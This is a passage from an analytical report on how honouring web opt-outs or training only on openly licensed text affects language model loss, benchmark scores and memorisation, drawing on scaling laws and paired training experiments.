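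Under the scaling law, each doubling of compute removes about 12 per cent of the loss above E, provided the developer divides the compute in the best way between a larger model and more tokens. At 10²⁶ operations, the best division is about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, which leaves a loss 0.063 above E. That much compute is realistic for a leading developer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to company figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

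At that scale, closing a gap in loss of 0.001 takes about 9 per cent more compute. Closing a gap of 0.018 takes four times the compute, and 0.090 takes roughly 150 times. Smaller runs need a smaller increase to close the same gap, because they have more loss left to remove. At 10²⁴ operations, closing a gap of 0.018 takes slightly less than twice the compute.

These figures are equivalents, and spending that much wouldn't always let a restricted developer catch up. If it uses 460 billion tokens once, it can only spend more on a larger model. At a trillion parameters, the model's limited size adds just 0.032 to the loss, so even an infinitely large model would still trail by almost 0.06. To close the gap, the developer has to repeat its text, find more of it, or learn more from each token.

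### How far to trust the estimates

The formula does not account for what the tokens contain, and the loss is an average over all kinds of test text. A model could get noticeably worse at medicine while its average loss changed by only a thousandth. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data, mathematical text, high-quality code and languages other than English among the areas where text is already scarce. Opt-outs removed 13.5 per cent of the mathematical pages that the Apertus team checked, so they can substantially reduce the text available in one of these areas.

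However, a formula that only counts tokens does not capture whether one kind of text can replace another, or whether filtering improves a corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced half of an 84-billion-token English corpus with Python code, and the model's average score on 19 language tasks did not fall. They also got better results by keeping only the quarter of a corpus that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and repeating it about twice.

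The law's constants are old and come from small training runs. DeepMind's models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens. Applying the law to 36 trillion tokens means extrapolating to 72 times the longest run. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the chart only to within about 0.01, which is ten times the size of the opt-out gap. Averaging over 240 points removes some of that noise, but their value for B still has a standard error of 1,293, more than half of B.

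Running the cases with other constants shows how much this matters. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their own constants to 54 of DeepMind's runs on C4, and these give the same three answers, 0.001, 0.090 and 0.018. The agreement is reassuring, but the two sets of constants are not independent, since both come from the same laboratory's experiments. The faulty 2022 constants, with the exponents unrounded, give 0.0017, 0.14 and 0.03. An estimate from this law is probably right about the order of magnitude, but its second digit is unreliable.

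Later work supports the same conclusion. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about how to train the models and fit the curve can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more favourable, but it confirms the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, which does not depend on estimating the size of a loss gap accurately. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors in predicting the results of longer training were more than twice as large as the new formula's, although the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

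The 0.018 comes from the limit of the repetition formula, where the formula is least reliable. In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. But a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models they trained for 44 passes, for which the formula predicted a much lower final loss than they measured. When fitting the formula, they left out the runs they could identify as harmed in this way. The 78 passes in the table are well beyond 44. With ordinary training methods, the 0.025 for sixteen passes is a safer figure, though it is also an extrapolation to a much larger corpus.

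### Learning more from scarce text

Memorisation is partly a fault of the training method, and researchers have begun to correct it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They expect these conditions to become normal, because pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent.

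The experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much higher weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, fixed this. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With higher weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, even for models 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text. This is evidence that poor settings caused at least part of the penalty for oversized models in the earlier experiments.

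The team then trained several models on the same text, in different random orders, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each, combined this way, did better than the team's estimate for a single infinitely large model, probably because each model picks up different patterns from the same text. To match the loss reached by combining all these methods, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data, even with unlimited compute.

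If that multiplier held for 460 billion tokens, the gap would disappear on paper. Repetition makes those tokens worth about 7.5 trillion, and 5.17 times that is 39 trillion, slightly more than the 36 trillion in the comparison. But 460 billion tokens is 2,300 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments, and their prediction that the advantage will persist in larger corpora is also an extrapolation. The multiplier also describes the limit of infinitely many models of infinite size, which no developer can train.

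The team used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others, to compress eight models into one with 300 million parameters. This model kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining the eight. It is cheaper to run than all eight together, but the developer still has to train them first.

Their experiment on mathematics is more relevant to opt-outs, because mathematics is one of the subjects opt-outs affect most. They trained an existing model further on specialised mathematical web pages. Repeating 4 billion tokens and combining several models worked better than ordinary training on all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. At that rate, a developer that loses a seventh of its mathematical pages could more than make up for the loss, provided the remaining pages cover the same topics.

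*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also holds the distinct text fixed and looks for the lowest loss that any amount of compute can reach. Rivals can read these papers too, but for now the methods help a restricted developer more, because a company with plenty of fresh text gets more from its compute by training on that text. This advantage will fade when unrestricted developers also run short of new text.

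### Lower loss and better abilities

Developers care about loss because it tends to predict what a model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the loss of the company's pretrained models on a sample of its own code that was not in their training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4's was about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to OpenAI, nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

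The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.08, close to the 0.090 gap between using 460 billion tokens once and using 36 trillion. But the two numbers are on different scales, so they don't show that a developer limited to open text would be a whole generation behind. OpenAI's number was measured on code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose, and with software that splits text into tokens differently.

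Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to OpenAI. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

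Models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ widely in benchmark performance, according to figures that IT之家 took from Kaplan's article. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

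Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how loss relates to scores, since neither had the extra training in reasoning that o1 and o3 received. The model with the lower loss, by 0.028, scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a gap of 0.018 in loss would lower the score by about 6 points, roughly the difference between o1 and o3. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that good post-training can make up for a moderate disadvantage in pretraining data. A restricted developer can narrow the gap with its rivals this way only if its post-training is better than theirs, and rules against using customers' conversations or AI-generated text could make that harder.

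### Whether faster progress shrinks the handicap

Dividing a gap in loss by the speed at which loss is falling converts the gap into a delay. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that speed from OpenAI's data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after February 2026. The table uses both speeds to calculate the delay in each of the three cases. It also shows how long compute would have to grow to make up the gap, at the fourfold annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite.

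| Case | Gap in loss | Equivalent compute at 10²⁶ operations | Delay by growth in compute | Delay at OpenAI's earlier pace | Delay at OpenAI's pace since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | 0.001 | 1.09 times | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 days |
| Open text, repeated to the limit | 0.018 | 4 times | 1 year | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| Open text, used once | 0.090 | 150 times | 3.6 years | 4 years | 7 months |

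The growth in compute and OpenAI's earlier pace give similar delays, but this is partly a coincidence, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code. If the last column is right, a rule that would have delayed a developer by most of a year in 2024 delays it by a month and a half in 2026.

The new pace may not be steady. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the sudden drop came when the delayed research and compute arrived together. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this, since it mainly credits long-term investments in research and compute, and automation to a smaller extent. If the argument is right, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.05 a year, is a better guide, and a gap of 0.018 equals about four months of progress.

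The measurement may also have faults. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it, and that the sample of test code is small. thezvi also reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A restricted developer would need a comparison like this, on a shared test, to state its lag with any confidence.

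Measures of overall ability show less acceleration than loss does. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Doubling the pace would shorten a ten-month delay to five months.

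Fewer months of delay may not mean a smaller disadvantage, either. When the whole field moves seven times as fast, a six-week lead gives a rival the same advantage in loss that a ten-month lead used to. The shorter delay helps a developer that only needs to reach a certain level soon, for example to sell a useful product, but not one whose influence depends on matching its rivals' models at any given time. OpenAI also expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in intelligence as models approach the lowest loss possible. If so, the same gap in loss will mean a larger gap in ability in future than it does today.

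The gap changes as developers use more compute. Suppose the unrestricted developer's 36 trillion tokens are all distinct, and it too repeats them until nothing more can be gained. By the repetition formula, its lead over the 460 billion open tokens grows from 0.018 to 0.032, while the gap from an 8 per cent opt-out shrinks from 0.001 to about 0.0004 if both sides repeat their text in the same way. More compute therefore reduces the disadvantage of honouring opt-outs. It increases the disadvantage of relying on a small open corpus, unless the corpus grows or its owner learns more from each token than its rivals do.

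## Testing opt-outs by training the same model twice

The scaling estimate counts only tokens, so it cannot show whether the blocked pages contain something that other pages lack. The most direct way to find out is to train the same model twice, once with the blocked text and once without it. Fan and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, the educational web corpus that loses about 8 per cent of its tokens to opt-outs. They call the difference in performance between the two models the data compliance gap. The gap depends on the subject of the test, the model's size and design, and the amount of training.

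### From scratch or in the final stage

The exact method is to train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and the other on what remains after retroactive filtering, with everything else identical. This requires a full training run for each corpus. Another method uses less compute. It starts with a model trained only on the filtered corpus and adds the blocked text during the cooldown, the last stage of pretraining, when developers gradually reduce how far each step adjusts the parameters. A copy of the model goes through the same stage without the blocked text. This only approximates the gap, though it resembles the position of a developer that gains access to more text late in training.

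Every model had 1.5 billion parameters and followed the design of Meta's Llama. Training each from-scratch model on 100 billion tokens took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/45 of the compute for Kandpal and colleagues' 1-trillion-token run. The final-stage test used a short run of 90 billion tokens with a 10-billion-token cooldown, and a long run of 1.6 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-token cooldown.

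A run of 100 billion tokens uses only about 2 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, so neither from-scratch model ran short of text. The comparison therefore measures the effect of losing the blocked pages' content, not the effect of having fewer pages to train on.

### General knowledge

Fan and colleagues gave the from-scratch models ten standard tests of school science, common sense, language and academic knowledge. They also trained a third model on the filtered corpus without the 1,158 news publishers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

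| Test | With blocked text | Without it | Without it or the news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
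| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Published average | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without Winogrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

On the published averages, the model without blocked text is 0.3 points ahead. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, in which the model chooses between two possible words to complete a sentence, so that guessing scores 50. Without Winogrande, the model trained on blocked text leads by 0.3 points instead. But the model that lost the news publishers too, and so had the least text to draw on, is level with it. The likeliest explanation is that all these differences are noise. (The third model's ten scores actually average 42.75, not the printed 42.6, a slip too small to matter.)

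Other experiments show how large the noise is. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of nearly the same size on 100 billion tokens. They trained three for each corpus, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. On most tests, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora. Scores also fluctuate within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, more than the 1.3-point gap between Fan and colleagues' first two models on that test.

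If every test varied by 2 points between runs, independently of the others, the difference between two ten-test averages would vary by about 0.9 points by chance. One pair of runs can therefore rule out a gap of more than about 2 points, but it cannot distinguish a gap of half a point from none. CommonsenseQA adds almost nothing to the comparison, because each question has five possible answers and all three models scored close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

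The model trained without blocked text did noticeably worse on two kinds of question in Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual knowledge. One kind draws on tables, lists and databases, and the other contains claims altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that the blocked scientific and medical sites hold many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model reject falsehoods. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test either by restoring only that kind of text from the start of training. Removing the news publishers did not lower scores on Pinocchio's questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

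### The medical gap

For the final-stage test, Fan and colleagues took the blocked sites that had lost the most documents and sorted them into news, medicine, and mathematics and science. They then restored one group at a time, in its natural proportion. Only restoring the medical sites had what they consider a consistent effect, which appeared on PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of biomedical papers, and on Pinocchio's domain-specific questions about public health and science.

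| Blocked text restored | PubMedQA, short run | Domain-specific, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Domain-specific, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 41.5 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medicine | 57.0 | 42.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

In the longer training run, which used 1.7 trillion tokens, restoring medical text raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. In the shorter run, which used 100 billion tokens, it lowered one score by 0.4 points and raised the other by 0.6. Those changes were no larger than the ones from restoring unrelated text.

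This may be because the two cooldowns contained different amounts of text from blocked medical sites. The 10 billion tokens from those sites make up only about 0.2 per cent of the mixture, so the short cooldown contained only about 22 million tokens of their text and the long one about 220 million. A model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens may also learn more from a specialised article because it has learned the basics.

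But the appendix reports the reverse pattern across Pinocchio as a whole, where leaving out medical text produced a clear gap after the short run and a smaller one after the long run. Both results could hold if longer training on permitted text teaches the common facts that most of Pinocchio tests, while specialised medical facts remain scarce outside the blocked sites. However, 22 million tokens from sites like WebMD seem unlikely to improve a small model's general factual knowledge, so the gap after the short run may be noise.

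The gap after the long cooldown is also uncertain. PubMedQA's standard test set has 500 questions, so the 1.6-point gap is eight questions, from one run of each model. The 2.4-point difference on domain-specific questions is better evidence, but mathematics and science text raised the same score by 1.1 points. The model trained from scratch with blocked text had also read about 200 million tokens from the medical sites, nearly as many as the long cooldown contained, yet its advantage did not stand out on domain-specific questions.

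Timing could explain that last difference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering text only towards the end of training is far less effective than filtering throughout, in models with up to 521 million parameters. Text used early in training evidently continues to influence the model, so adding text at the end may not have the same effect as including it from the start.

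Seven of the nine medical sites publish health advice or news, although Fan and colleagues describe the gap as one in biomedical research. The other two are the JAMA Network and biomedcentral.com, which hosts BioMed Central's open-access journals. These journals use Creative Commons licences, and developers can download many of the papers in bulk from PubMed Central, a US government archive, without crawling the site that blocks them. The study doesn't divide the 10 billion tokens by site, so nobody can tell how much of the gap these papers would close. The developer would still face the same conflict between licence and robots.txt as with Stack Exchange.

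### Blocked articles survive as copies

The gap in general knowledge is small partly because much of the text on the websites the filter removes also appears elsewhere. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the corpus for sequences of fifty words or tokens (50-grams) from three blocked sites. Filtering reduced the share of documents containing a passage from nytimes.com only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. The share fell from 0.702 to 0.637 per cent for medicalxpress.com, a medical news site, and from 0.539 to 0.348 per cent for stackexchange.com.

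Not every match is a copy of a blocked article. The team read the matching documents and found that many from the *New York Times* had been republished, including a report on Google's quantum computing laboratory posted in full on another website. The medicalxpress.com matches were mostly texts that the site had taken from other sources, such as a Stanford University press release and an Associated Press story. The Stack Exchange matches were largely quotations that also appear elsewhere, including a stanza of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

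Publishers also duplicate their own work. *Reading the News* (2026) reports that the newspapers of the Swedish group Bonnier News often run each other's articles. The paper's cleaning process cut 21.7 million articles to 14.6 million, partly by removing near-duplicates. Filtering out one newspaper can therefore leave copies of its articles in another.

Because of these copies, the rule only partly meets the ethical aim of leaving out work by people who object to AI training, though it does respect a site operator's wish that nobody train on that site's pages. The remaining copies may partly explain why Fan and colleagues measured such a small gap. Removing the copies as well might widen the gap, but they didn't test this.

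*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues, much as the Copyright Alliance does, that owners cannot opt out every copy of a work. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* makes a similar point about images and other media, arguing that a scraper that finds a picture through a link on a second website will never read the original site's robots.txt. Spawning has an interest in this argument because it provides opt-out tools that work on individual files. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* distinguishes location-based signals like robots.txt, which cover whatever is on a website, from unit-based signals, which apply to a particular work and, unlike location-based ones, could follow an article to another site.

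Fan and colleagues answer that it is hard to tell permitted from forbidden text document by document, and that robots.txt remains the most practical and enforceable standard. Their search suggests that a developer could go further and delete every remaining document that shares a long passage with a blocked page. Doing this for the *New York Times* would remove only about 0.27 per cent of the filtered corpus. But it would also delete reviews and essays that quote an article, and applying the same rule to Stack Exchange would delete "The Raven". Deleting only documents that reproduce most of an article would avoid much of this unwanted deletion. The developer would also have to keep the blocked articles to search for matches, which some owners would dislike almost as much as training on them.

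Even then, the developer would need to know who owns the text. The Associated Press sells its stories to many outlets, and universities send out press releases hoping others will print them. If medicalxpress.com reprints a Stanford press release and blocks crawlers, that is weak evidence that Stanford objects to the use of its release.

### What the models remembered of the *New York Times*

Leaving out blocked text should at least make a model less likely to reproduce it. To test this, Fan and colleagues gave the models the first 256 tokens of each of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and compared their continuations with the originals. The longest matching sequence averaged 23.1 for the model trained from scratch with blocked text and 21.3 for the one trained without it, a reduction of 8 per cent. Both models copied very little, with scores of 0.63 and 0.51 respectively on BLEU, which measures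 overlapping phrases on a scale of 0 to 100.

The team also used the AI model DeepSeek-R1 to write two sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with four answers each. The first set asked the two trained models to pick the true continuation of an excerpt. The model trained with the blocked text got 50.6 per cent right, and the one trained without it got 48.6. The second set asked about facts from the articles, and they scored 28.9 and 27.5. Fan and colleagues conclude that filtering reduces memorisation but also removes some specific knowledge. It makes sense that filtering would lower the scores, but the 1.4-point gap on the factual questions amounts to only 14 questions, and both scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

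Longer training removed even this difference. After 1.7 trillion tokens of filtered text, the model got 30.2 per cent of the factual questions right, against 30.1 for a copy that had received blocked news in its cooldown. It also picked the true continuation 50.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the shorter-trained model that had read the blocked text. GPT-4o answered 89.8 per cent of the factual questions correctly without being shown the articles. It may have trained on the *Times*, learned the same facts elsewhere or guessed well, so the score cannot show how much a large model would lose if the newspaper were left out of its training data.

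Memorisation can also grow sharply with model size. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that 1 per cent of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* could be extracted from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 32 per cent from the 70-billion-parameter version, though for some other books the share hardly changed. Filtering might therefore prevent much more copying in a large model than it did at 1.5 billion parameters, if it also catches the copies on other sites.

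### Larger models and rarer facts

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been too small to absorb much of the blocked text, and that they could not reliably test mathematics and science, which often require reasoning. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives a reason to expect larger models to lose more when text is removed. In its experiments, models trained on an unfiltered web crawl eventually overtook models trained on filtered versions, and this happened earlier with larger models. But those filters were designed to improve quality, and two of them discarded more than 70 per cent of the text, so the result may not apply to an 8 per cent loss.

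Small experiments predict large ones fairly well when the corpora differ clearly. Magnusson and colleagues found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80 per cent of the time. Two versions of FineWeb-Edu that share 92 per cent of their text are harder to rank, because their scores will probably be close together, and Heineman and colleagues expect rankings to be less reliable in that case.

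The choice of questions matters as much as the size of the model. Facts about school science appear on thousands of websites, so a test of them would be among the last to show a loss. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts such as the birthday of a little-known artist. They deleted 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30 per cent, because the reference pages belonged to publishers that use the AI controls offered by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Obscure facts may therefore depend on blocked sites much more than an 8 per cent loss of tokens suggests, although some of them probably appear on other pages too. The revised test leaves out many of the facts that a model trained without those sites is most likely to lack.

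No one appears to have published a larger repeat of the opt-out experiment by December 2026. The Apertus models, from an overlapping Swiss team, are much larger and honour the same opt-outs, but measuring the gap would require an otherwise identical model trained with the blocked text.

The closest larger-scale comparison is older and concerns copyright in general. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues in Norway trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without publishers' books and newspapers, for the same number of steps (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). The model with the extra text scored 6.73 per cent higher on average across a set of Norwegian tests. Adding only newspapers in a further stage of training raised scores by 6.37 per cent, while adding only fiction lowered them by 1.40 per cent.

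This result may differ from the finding that English newspapers hardly matter because the extra text, and the foreign-language text added to balance it, increased the Norwegian corpus from 40 billion words to 82 billion. Norwegian also has far less web text that could replace a newspaper. When the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the difference almost disappeared. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the extra pretraining left less to gain, or that Mistral had already trained on similar material.

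A later episode in the same project is closer to an opt-out. After seeing the results, some newspaper owners disputed the terms on which their papers were included even in the smaller corpus. The team removed about 1 billion words, or about 2.5 per cent, and trained new models, some from scratch and some starting from Mistral. These performed as well as the old ones. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' main result, in models almost five times the size of theirs.

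### Repeating the test today

The January 2025 opt-outs are out of date. By September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Fan and colleagues offer three resources for a new test: a tool that checks whether a site permits crawling, lists of more than 487,000 English and 333,000 multilingual sites that restrict it, and a label for every document in FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and FineWeb-Edu.

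The developer also has to decide what counts as an opt-out. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommended thirteen techniques to publishers in March 2026, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) points out that some signals are defaults. The German hosting provider PixelX, for example, adds an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files by default, though customers can change it. Comparing the results when such defaults are and aren't counted as opt-outs would show how much the results depend on choices that site owners may never have made.

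The amount of data lost can depend even more on how a developer treats sites without a recorded signal. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) calculated that excluding every site missing from their robots.txt database would discard about 96 per cent of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, while excluding only known objectors removes about 2 per cent.

Training three models on each corpus would give a usable estimate of the noise. Three pairs of runs at 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens need about an eighth of the compute of Kandpal and colleagues' 1-trillion-token run. Averaging the last few saved versions of each model would reduce the noise further. Measuring the probability that a model gives to the right answer, instead of only counting correct answers, would also help. Magnusson's and Heineman's teams both found this measure more informative in small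 experiments. At least one pair of larger models is also needed to find out whether the gap grows with size.

Training on two more corpora would answer questions the original experiment left open. One would exclude the republished copies as well as the blocked sites, to show how much a stricter rule reduces performance. The other would restore openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, to show how much of the medical gap they close. The tests should include questions whose answers come from blocked pages. For models large enough to answer them, the 809 questions Haas and colleagues deleted are a good starting set.

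Using more of the blocked text would make weak effects easier to detect. Xu and colleagues evaluate a new source of text by substituting it for 30 per cent of the data in a small model's cooldown. Blocked medical text made up about 0.2 per cent of Fan and colleagues' cooldown. If raising that share to 30 per cent did not change the model's score on medical questions, a developer could be fairly confident that the natural amount has little effect at that stage of training. If the score did change, the developer would still need to test the natural amount.

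All these comparisons require training on text whose owners have refused permission. De la Rosa and colleagues obtained the consent of Norwegian rights holders for their experiment and kept the models trained on publishers' material private. A developer that honours opt-outs on principle could make the same arrangement with a few medical publishers, and that would be enough to test the largest reported gap.

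## Text models trained only on openly licensed data

Training only on openly licensed text excludes far more of the web than honouring opt-outs does, so any effect on the model should be much easier to detect. Several teams have trained models under this rule. The best of these models score about as well on average as models of the same size that Meta trained on unlicensed text in 2023. But that average depends heavily on code, and developers who don't follow this rule can use openly licensed code too.

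The approach dates from at least 2023, when researchers trained a language model called SILO on the Open License Corpus, 0.85 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 12 sources. SILO could retrieve text from a separate store of copyrighted books and news while answering, but was never trained on it. Kandpal and colleagues point out that one of the corpus's sources, conversations from the forum Hacker News, has no open licence. Their own corpus, the Common Pile, published in 2025, is about nine times as large and draws on 30 sources.

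### Choosing what to repeat

Kandpal and colleagues first cleaned the text. Their software dropped most non-English text, scans with too many misread characters, and documents that a classifier rated as toxic. It also compared documents across all sources and treated two as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences.

The team then had to decide how much of each source to use. US patents make up 36 per cent of the filtered text, but their repetitive wording is unlike most writing. To judge quality, the researchers trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on each of the larger sources. The size of a source had little to do with how well its model scored. They set the proportions by hand, giving more weight to sources whose models did well and assuming that the smallest sources were good. An automatic method did no better.

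| Source | Filtered size | Passes in a 1-trillion-token run | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access research papers (peS2o) | 183 GB | 6 | 27% |
| Stack Exchange | 90 GB | 6 | 13% |
| Program code | 260 GB | 2 | 13% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 58 GB | 6 | 9% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 57 GB | 6 | 9% |
| Discussions on GitHub | 40 GB | 6 | 6% |
| US patents | 661 GB | 0.25 | 4% |
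| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 147 GB | 1 | 4% |

The team also made six passes over most of the small sources. Adding papers from the preprint archive arXiv brings the share of research literature to 34 per cent. For the last 38 billion tokens, the team switched to a narrower selection, in which open-access books, code, Wikimedia sites and Stack Exchange each supplied about 15 to 17 per cent.

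The run left out three-quarters of the patents and of three other large collections, so it used only about 315 billion distinct tokens. The repetition itself probably did little harm, because by the repetition formula, six passes through a text are worth about as much as one pass through 5.3 times as much fresh text.

Kandpal and colleagues also left out text written by AI models. They argue that nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce output that others may openly license. This separate restriction may account for some of the difference from corpora that include such text.

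### The same model trained on seven corpora

Kandpal and colleagues compared the mixture with other corpora by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. They call the filtered and reweighted mixture the Comma dataset, after the models they later trained on it. The other openly licensed corpora were the Open License Corpus, KL3M and Common Corpus, a multilingual collection from the French company Pleias. The unlicensed corpora were the Pile, which EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources in 2020, and two web corpora, the lightly filtered OSCAR and the carefully filtered FineWeb.

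| Corpus | Openly licensed? | Published average | Average of the seven reported tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 36.2 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 37.3 | 35.3 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
| Common Corpus | Yes, but disputed | 37.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| The Pile | No | 39.6 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 |
| Comma dataset | Yes | 40.8 | 39.2 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
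| OSCAR | No | 40.9 | 39.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| FineWeb | No | 43.7 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |

The published averages are higher than the averages of the seven reported scores. An eighth score between 50 and 53 for each model would explain the difference. Small models typically score in that range on Winogrande, a test the team says it left out because the Comma dataset contains related material. The ranking is the same either way, and the gap between the Comma dataset and FineWeb is 2.9 points on the published averages and 3.2 on the recalculated ones.

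Each of these corpora has at least 28 billion tokens, so the comparison measures the kind of text each contains and how well its makers selected it. The Comma dataset does best of the openly licensed corpora on nearly every test and is roughly level with OSCAR. It also matches FineWeb on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. The MMLU result means little because random guessing would score 25 and no model reached 30.

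HellaSwag and PIQA account for about 70% of the total gap to FineWeb. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity, and in PIQA it picks which of two methods would work for a practical task, often a household one. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on text about topics such as hobbies and sports, and on personal blogs and tutorials.

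The Common Pile contains little everyday writing. People who explain online how to mend a bicycle or remove a stain rarely attach an open licence, whereas funders often require one for research papers, and US federal employees' work is automatically in the public domain. The Common Pile's recipe site, Foodista, contributes 80 megabytes, and its news sites about 300. A model trained on this mixture therefore gets far more text about cell biology than about cooking.

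The Comma dataset was at a disadvantage because about 13 per cent of it is code, which could hardly raise the model's score when none of these tests measures it. It also had an advantage, because the team had used the same tests to choose the dataset's proportions. FineWeb's makers had selected those tests in the first place, so neither corpus was entirely new to them. The Comma dataset also includes a small collection of questions and exercises designed for training models. Without it, the HellaSwag score fell from 39.9 to 37.6, and the published average fell by 0.8 points.

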